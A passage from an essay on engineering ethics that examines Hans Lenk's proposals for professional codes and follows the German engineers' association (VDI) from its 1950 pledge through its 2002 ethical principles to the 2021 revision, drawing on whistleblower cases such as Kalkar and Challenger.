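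They also want codes to state priorities and criteria for decisions. Lenk's own priority rules are meant to provide these. The word "paramount" already puts public safety above loyalty to a client, but it does not establish which of two conflicting public interests comes first, or how likely a danger must be before an engineer has to act.

A third remedy is arbitration backed by sanctions. Lenk argues that only procedures for negotiating disputes or imposing sanctions make the ideals in a code effective. Kornwachs similarly writes that an ethics without institutions to reward and punish remains ineffective. Wollasch writes that associations can expel members, cut them off from information or refuse them services. These measures would hurt a consultant who depends on the association's good name, but they hardly affect a company that does not belong to it.

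In his 1981 Bitburg lecture, *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The Challenge to Ethics from Technological Power"), Lenk doubted that a standing commission could judge all the wider consequences of basic research. He thought it would be as overburdened as an individual scientist. In his view, commissions worked when they had detailed technical tasks, such as setting emission limits. An arbitration panel for engineers meets this condition if it decides particular disputes rather than trying to oversee technology as a whole.

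Lenk and Maring would also like codes to acquire a kind of legal force. They suggest using general clauses such as section 138 of the German Civil Code, which voids legal transactions that offend against good morals. A court has to decide what good morals require, and a professional code could help. Lenk and Maring give no example, but a contract that obliged an engineer to conceal a serious danger might be void for this reason. Section 138 would not, however, give her a right to keep her job or speak to the press. This remedy also depends on the first one, because if codes still mix ethics with ethos, a court could end up enforcing the profession's business interests.

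Another proposal is to appoint ombudsmen, independent people to whom an engineer could turn in confidence. In 2009 Lenk recalled that he had proposed ombudsmen and ethics committees as early as 1981, particularly in connection with engineering associations. He wrote that at Bitburg he had also called for trusted ethics advisers in technology firms and projects. Lenk is more tentative in the printed lecture. On the ombudsman for future generations, he only asks why Germany should not have a federal commissioner for their interests, and his twelve closing theses recommend professional ethics and training, not ombudsmen. He may have gone further in discussion.

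In 2009 Lenk pointed to "ethical officers" in American firms, though someone on the firm's payroll is hardly neutral. He also described an initiative within an international network of engineers and scientists that offered help to whistleblowers. It called for laws requiring workplace ombudsmen and for binding codes of ethics in employment contracts. Lenk supported the initiative but thought it rather powerless and its demands general and not very practicable. Ropohl noted in the same year that Germany still had no neutral arbitration body. The state's external reporting office now partly fills this gap.

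Finally, Lenk wants engineering students to work through realistic cases. He complained in 1981 that nobody, as far as he could see, was telling engineers about the ethical problems of their subject. By 2009 the civil and electrical engineering faculties at Karlsruhe required one course that went beyond the discipline, and he still considered German universities far behind American ones. Under American accreditation rules, engineering graduates are now expected to recognise their ethical responsibilities.

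Lenk became more open to oaths over time. In 1981 he found an academic oath somewhat quaint, noting that most doctoral candidates had once signed such a promise. He and Maring later included binding professional vows among the measures that could support a code.

### The American electrical engineers

Lenk took the IEEE as his model for much of this. According to him, it had long had an ethics board to judge cases, which went back to the work of the electrical engineer Stephen Unger. It turned real conflicts into anonymous case studies for students and created the small prize that the BART engineers received. It also published lists of "unethical" companies, sometimes naming people in them.

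One of Lenk's cases shows what such a board can do. An electrical engineer helping to develop a new prosthesis warned of dangers, and the people in charge blocked him. He went to the IEEE, whose ethics body took up the matter and secured the changes. It succeeded because it could put pressure on an organisation that had ignored its own engineer. This case is better evidence for Lenk's position than the BART case, in which the IEEE's brief did not win the engineers their jobs back.

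The blacklists are harder to defend. Lenk calls them delicate, open to abuse and perhaps legally questionable, but says they worked. He gives no example of a company that was listed or a practice that ended because of a listing. A mistaken listing could ruin an innocent person, so an association would at least need to hear the accused and allow an appeal.

The IEEE has kept some parts of this model. It still has a committee for ethics and members' conduct, and it can censure, suspend or expel members. The prize survives as the Carl Barus Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest. In 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline to help engineers in trouble directly, but closed it about a year later. Its leadership then barred the ethics committee from advising individual engineers, a decision that Unger strongly criticised. In 2020 the IEEE added a ban on retaliation against people who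 report violations of its code. The ban applies to managers who are members, but not to the companies they work for.

The use of anonymous cases has lasted better, particularly at the NSPE, whose ethics board still publishes opinions on them. Students and practising engineers can learn from these opinions, but an opinion does not protect someone whose employer ignores it.

### Ladd, Davis and Grunwald

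The American philosopher John Ladd rejected the idea of a professional code of ethics in *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), whose subtitle calls the quest "an intellectual and moral confusion". Ladd understands ethics as open-ended reflection and argument. In his view, an association can no more settle an ethical question by vote than it can settle a question of physics, and if it attaches sanctions to its principles, it turns them into something like law. Ladd also feared that codes make professionals complacent and draw their attention to dealings with clients and colleagues rather than to their profession's effects on society.

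Lenk accepts much of this. He denies that a code can be the final moral authority, and admits that the provisions needed to apply one are legal or quasi-legal. He recalls a Karlsruhe professor who said that engineers had had their moon landing and the humanities should now have theirs by solving the problems of value and responsibility. Lenk replied that ethics experts can analyse such problems and make people aware of them but cannot take over anyone's responsibility. An association cannot take it over either.

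Ladd shows that a code cannot make an act right or wrong, but his argument does not rule out binding rules for an association. Lenk can treat these rules as conditions of membership, which a member has a moral duty to keep unless a weightier moral norm forbids it. Ladd's worry about misplaced attention is harder to answer, because the advertising disputes before the NSPE's committee are what he would have predicted.

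Michael Davis, another American philosopher, defends codes in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He regards a code as an agreement among professionals who want to serve a common ideal and can do so better together than alone. It protects each of them from some competitive pressures, because each can expect most colleagues not to exploit her good conduct. She benefits from their restraint, so fairness requires her to do her part. Davis applies this to Robert Lund, the Thiokol engineer whose superior told him, before the Challenger launch, to put on his management hat. Lund might have weighed safety against other goals as a manager, but he was also an engineer, and members of that profession rely on one another to put safety first.

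Davis offers a way out of the trap Lenk describes, but it works only under certain conditions. Suppose that feeling bad about exploiting a colleague who keeps the code would lower A's payoff in the table by two points. If B keeps the code, A now gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. If B breaks the code, A still does better by breaking it too. A should therefore keep the code if B is more likely than not to keep it. A well-known code can create that expectation, and visible enforcement can sustain it. The agreement fails among engineers who care nothing for fairness or who expect everyone else to cheat.

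The agreement could also help employees. If nearly all engineers kept the same code, an employer would have trouble finding Ropohl's less scrupulous colleague to carry out an order that another engineer had refused. But the employer has not joined the agreement and can still punish whoever refuses first, so even if Davis is right, engineers need the legal protection that Lenk demands.

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald doubts that engineers need explicit ethical reflection as often as its advocates suppose. In *Against Over-Estimating the Role of Ethics in Technology Development* (2000), he argues that most technical decisions take place within an existing framework of laws, standards and customs. Engineers can rely on this framework as long as it is sufficiently complete, consistent and clear, and people accept and follow it. They need ethical reflection when the framework does not meet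 these conditions. Even then, ethics can advise society but not decide for it.

Several of Lenk's own examples support Grunwald. Engineers do not need moral philosophy to know that an inspector should not sign for work never done, or that dumping waste in the Rhine at night is wrong. In these cases they needed enforcement and protection more than a better account of their duties. Lenk himself warns against carrying codes too far.

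According to Lenk, NASA's project manager pointed out during the telephone conference before the Challenger launch that no rule restricted launches at particular temperatures. The engineers had evidence of danger but no prohibition to cite, and they had to decide how much doubt was enough to stop a launch. A code that puts safety first in cases of doubt can help engineers in that position, provided that the person with the final say also considers himself bound by it.

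## The German engineers' association and its ethical principles

### From the pledge of 1950 to the philosophers' group

In 1950, the VDI published the *Bekenntnis des Ingenieurs* ("Engineer's Pledge"), its first ethical statement for engineers after the Second World War. Takashi Kitano, in *ドイツにおける技術倫理の特徴* ("Characteristics of Technology Ethics in Germany", 2009), traces the pledge to the VDI's reflection on its part in the war. The National Socialist regime had brought the association under its control, and Fritz Todt, who built the autobahns for Hitler and was minister of armaments from 1940, became its chairman in the late 1930s.

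According to the pledge, engineers should serve humanity and not bow to people who despise human rights and misuse technology. They should also place the honour of their profession above economic advantage, a demand closer to professional ethos than to ethics. Ropohl objected that the pledge treats responsibility as an individual matter, and he found the same attitude in a VDI paper of 1980. The war supports his objection, because an engineer in an arms factory worked in a hierarchy that led up to the chairman of his own association, and a promise not to bow would have left him to face that hierarchy alone.

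In 1956 the VDI set up a section called "Mensch und Technik" ("Humans and Technology"). Its founders thought engineers had been too isolated in their specialisms during the war and needed to work with others. The philosophers who took part became known as the "VDI philosophers". Lenk wrote in 2009 that he had worked in their group for over two decades, and that at first it approached ethics rather indirectly. For a long time the section did not consider writing a new code.

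### Germany's late start

In the 1993 edition of *Technik und Ethik*, Lenk complained that Germany lagged behind the United States in codes of ethics, and argued that the VDI had to take the initiative despite the difficulties. The electrical engineers' association, the VDE, had already refused a proposal to adopt the IEEE's code in German translation, though Lenk gives neither a date nor the VDE's reasons. He adds that the VDE and VDI held colloquia on technology and responsibility, but that these remained very general and for a long time led to nothing definite.

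Kitano reports a more favourable explanation from Christoph Hubig, a Stuttgart philosopher who later helped to draft the VDI's principles. In European countries, other institutions did much of what codes did in the United States. In Germany, technical inspection associations (TÜV) supervised dangerous installations, while the VDI and the standards institute DIN wrote technical rules with legal force. Labour law also protected employees from dismissal much better than in the United States.

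To find out how German engineers fared in practice, the philosophers' group started a survey in the association's newspaper, *VDI Nachrichten*, which asked readers to report ethical violations in engineering and promised them anonymity. Ropohl was in charge. The paper had a circulation of 60,000, according to Lenk's chapter in Maring's collection, but only nine relevant cases came in. Some people concluded that all was well in Germany.

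Nine replies are poor evidence for that conclusion, because some engineers with something to report may not have come forward. Ropohl writes in the same collection that most such conflicts become known only when they reach a labour court. He also thinks that engineers grew more timid as industry cut jobs. His explanation is plausible, though the survey cannot confirm it either.

One of the nine cases concerned the nuclear power station at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. An electronics engineer working on the reactor's measuring instruments had seen problems with insulating material and changes in its shape, and doubted that a safety device was reliable. His company's management told him it had looked into the matter at once and that other safety systems would catch any measuring errors. It also mentioned the costs of checking every plug connection and of bad publicity, and threatened legal action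 if he went public.

He informed the public and the TÜV anyway, and the company dismissed him without notice. It threatened him with a penalty of half a million marks if he kept saying the plant was unsafe. When he did, it sued him and lost. The court expressly allowed him to call the reactor dangerous. As far as Lenk could tell, nothing changed at the plant. The reactor never went into operation, probably for economic and legal reasons, and the site became an amusement park.

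Lenk does not establish whether the engineer was right about the insulation. Management had a serious point about the other safety systems, since designers of nuclear plants include several in case one fails. But the cost of bad publicity had no bearing on whether the device worked. The case also weakens Hubig's explanation, because Germany had both an inspection body and labour law, and the engineer still lost his job after turning to the inspectors. The court protected his right to speak, but Lenk does not mention any court reinstating him.

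### Guideline VDI 3780

Before it had a modern code, the VDI produced VDI 3780, a guideline on technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's consequences and whether they are acceptable. Maring (2021), in *Ethikkodizes*, dates it to 1991. The guideline lists eight values that matter in engineering: functionality, economy, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. Teachers often present them as an octagon. According to a handout from Lehrerfortbildung Baden-Württemberg, a teacher-training service, anyone using the octagon must first decide which values and goals are relevant to the case and how they are related.

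A car manufacturer could use the guideline when considering a stronger petrol tank. The tank would make fires after a crash less likely, so it would serve safety and, through safety, health. It would also cost more, and its extra weight would increase fuel consumption and harm the environment. The guideline helps planners see everything at stake by distinguishing values that serve one another from values that compete, but it does not determine whether they should fit the tank.

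Lenk and Maring welcomed the guideline for making planners and engineers aware of such connections, and noted that the federal research minister had cited it. But they found its values too general and abstract to guide decisions. They argued that identifying a conflict between values is necessary but not enough to resolve it, because people also need standards for setting priorities. The guideline also does not cover the different types of responsibility.

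Lenk and Maring also objected that the guideline addresses everyone in science, society and politics who takes part in decisions about technology or is affected by them. It therefore cannot set out the particular duties of engineers. This is more a reason not to substitute the guideline for a code than a fault in it, and in 1996 they still considered a code urgently necessary. The guideline had suggested commissions for engineering ethics, and they wanted these to start by collecting material and drafting a code.

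### Who wrote the principles

The VDI began work on a code in spring 1997, when its advisory board on professional policy set up a committee on the ethical responsibility of engineers. Hubig later described the American example as an important influence. The BART case in particular had convinced people that a code needed to protect engineers who objected and provide bodies to support them.

The committee's first sketch gave engineers five tasks: recognise new problems early and warn of them, propose alternatives, criticise unsuitable legal rules, help set technical standards, and guard against misuse by lay people. None of these tasks dealt with an employer who ignores the warning. A fuller draft appeared in 2000 in a VDI report edited by Hubig. Maring and M. Führ wrote a chapter in the report on codes and legal rules.

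The final text is the VDI's *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), or "Ethical Principles of the Engineering Profession". Lenk dates it to 2001, but the printed version has a foreword from March 2002 by the VDI's president, Hubertus Christ. Christ credits the text to the "VDI philosophers" and representatives of other disciplines, without naming anyone. Kitano, who interviewed Hubig in 2009, names Hubig but not Lenk as one of the drafters. Lenk discussed the principles in 2009 without claiming to have written any of them. His long membership of the philosophers' group makes it likely that he had some influence on the text, but doesn't establish that he helped write it.

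The drafters avoided the title "code of ethics" because they wanted the text to bind the VDI as an institution as well as individual engineers, and they thought "code" would suggest that it bound only the engineers. In substance, however, the principles are a code of ethics in Lenk's sense.

### How far the principles meet Lenk's demands

Lenk wanted codes to separate morality from a profession's internal rules. The VDI largely achieved this by leaving out the internal rules. The principles contain nothing about fees, advertising or criticising colleagues, and they no longer include the pledge's appeal to professional honour.

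The first article of the principles also covers co-responsibility. Engineers are responsible for the consequences of their work, either alone or, where several people divide the work, jointly. In its report, the committee gave the example of developers who overlook the limited abilities of drivers or pilots and therefore share responsibility for operating errors they should have expected. The committee added that limited knowledge and power do not release an engineer from co-responsibility. This is consistent with Lenk's view that one should not look for a single culprit, but the principles omit his view that responsibility increases with power and knowledge. Under the principles, a junior designer and the head of development are both co-responsible, with no distinction in degree.

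The ranking of values in article 2.4 is the part closest to what Lenk had asked for. It puts human rights before utility, the public good before private interests, and sufficient safety before functionality and economy. These priorities match rules 1, 10 and 11 on his list. The article also puts human needs before any rights of nature, much as Lenk's rule 14 normally puts people before the environment and other species when the two conflict.

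But the word "sufficient" is vague. Ford could have argued that the Pinto was sufficiently safe because it was about as safe as comparable cars, and the article would not have refuted this. The article also says that the criteria for each value must come from dialogue with the public. That is reasonable for a new technology that society can discuss for years, but it is little help to an engineer who has to decide within days whether to approve a part.

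Under another article, engineers should avoid creating practical constraints, such as pressure to recover an investment, that leave people able only to react. This resembles Lenk's rule against closing off important options for future generations, but it also applies within a single project. A manufacturer that builds its machine tools before crash-testing the prototypes, as Lenk says Ford did with the Pinto, gives itself a financial reason to ignore a bad test result.

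For conflicts with an employer, article 3.4 tells engineers to seek institutional support and, if necessary, to consider alerting the public or refusing to continue the work. The VDI went further than the American umbrella code of 1984, which had asked engineers to consider disclosure, by including refusal. But the principles weakened a duty set out in the committee's report. Citing the collapse of the Berlin Congress Hall, the report said that engineers have a duty to warn the public, not just to consider it, if a breach of safety rules endangers lives and they cannot continue working for the client.

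Article 3.4 also says that engineers support the creation of suitable bodies, particularly within the VDI. The article does not establish such a body or specify who would sit on it, how it would hear a case or what sanctions it could impose. Lenk had argued that only such procedures make a code effective.

In the preamble, the VDI makes a larger promise, to take measures to inform, advise and protect the people involved and to mediate between them. Ropohl suggested it could do this with awards for responsible conduct, a fund for engineers in financial trouble, and an ethics commission or ombudsman. He wrote in Maring's collection that the VDI had done nothing by 2008 to keep its promise, and was instead campaigning under the slogan "Sachen machen" ("Making Things"). Hubig confirmed part of this criticism in 2009, when he told Kitano that advice centres, hotlines and systems of reward and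 punishment were still inadequate in Germany.

The principles closely follow Lenk and Maring in connecting ethics with law. According to the principles, general clauses in environmental, technical and labour law need engineers' judgement to give them content. Hubig writes that the drafters included such references to make the principles more binding. The same article ranks labour law above the professional code, and the code above private agreements. Even so, the principles could override a confidentiality clause in an engineer's contract only if a court used them to interpret the law, because her employer has not agreed to them. The employer's right to issue instructions is part of labour law, so it ranks above the principles in any case.

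Lenk and Maring wrote an essay on the new principles in 2004. In his 2009 chapter, Lenk wrote that the situation in Germany had begun to change only when they were adopted, and he hoped that they would gradually enter engineering courses. He considered both the principles and the American code of 1984 a considerable advance on the code of 1914, but still found the wording of both rather sweeping and vague. Ropohl, in the same book, praised the principles for their fairly clear language. Both judgements are defensible, because the principles are clear about what takes priority but vague about how much safety is enough and where an engineer can go for help.

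### The revision of 2021

Hubig described the principles as a "provisional morality", borrowing the term from Descartes. He meant rules that people can act on while their knowledge is incomplete and that they expect to revise. In the original text, the VDI asked engineers to help develop the principles further. The current version of its *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* dates from September 2021.

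The most obvious change concerns artificial intelligence. The new preamble mentions sustainability and the growing autonomy of technical systems as challenges for all fields of engineering. One article states that humans must ultimately remain responsible when engineers delegate decisions to autonomous AI systems. Lenk and Maring had already taken this view of computers. The trade outlet Home of Foundry quotes the article as evidence that the VDI supports the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act.

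Engineers must also ensure that people can always understand how an AI system reached its decisions. This is demanding, because developers often cannot explain why a large neural network produced a particular result. The revision adds eight unranked values for such systems: explainability, transparency, accountability, reliability, functional safety, data protection, cybersecurity and fairness. These values can conflict, for example if a less explainable system for detecting cracks in aircraft parts is more reliable than an explainable one. The list identifies this conflict but does not resolve it, so Lenk and Maring's criticism of VDI 3780 applies here too.

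The VDI also changed its general ranking by dropping the priority of human needs over the rights of nature and placing environmental protection beside human rights, with both ahead of utility. The new ranking gives the environment more weight than Lenk's rule 14 does, but it no longer indicates what to do when human rights and environmental protection conflict. The other priorities are almost the same as before.

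Co-responsibility has become less prominent. The first article no longer says that engineers who divide their work are jointly responsible for its consequences. The term now appears only in passages about informing users and about the effects of an AI component on a larger system. The new text does use Lenk's term "role responsibility" for engineers, but mainly to list the non-technical skills they need.

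The rule on obeying the law has also changed. In 2002 engineers had to obey the law of the country they worked in unless it contradicted universal moral principles. Now they may disobey only laws that contradict international conventions. An engineer can more easily tell whether a law contradicts a convention than whether it contradicts a moral principle, but a law can be unjust without violating any convention. Lenk's priority rules would still allow her to disobey such a law.

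### What help the VDI offers

The revision weakened the passages on support. The VDI now "promotes" protective measures instead of taking them. Engineers in a conflict should use institutional support, and the text says that an office for initial advice "could" prevent conflicts from escalating. It no longer mentions setting up such bodies within the VDI. Engineers may still go public or refuse to work, but only as a last resort.

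The VDI's *Digitaler Infoflyer* lists personal career advice and help with professional legal questions among the benefits of membership. A lawyer could explain to a member how to report a defect without losing legal protection, which might have been very useful to the Kalkar engineer. But legal advice serves one side, whereas the neutral body that Lenk and Ropohl wanted would hear both sides and put pressure on the employer.

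The VDI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2023) also describes an electronic system for anonymous complaints under Germany's supply chain law. The system covers risks to human rights and the environment connected with the VDI's suppliers. An engineer who wants to report a danger at her own firm would normally use the channels under the Whistleblower Protection Act, whether or not she belongs to the VDI.
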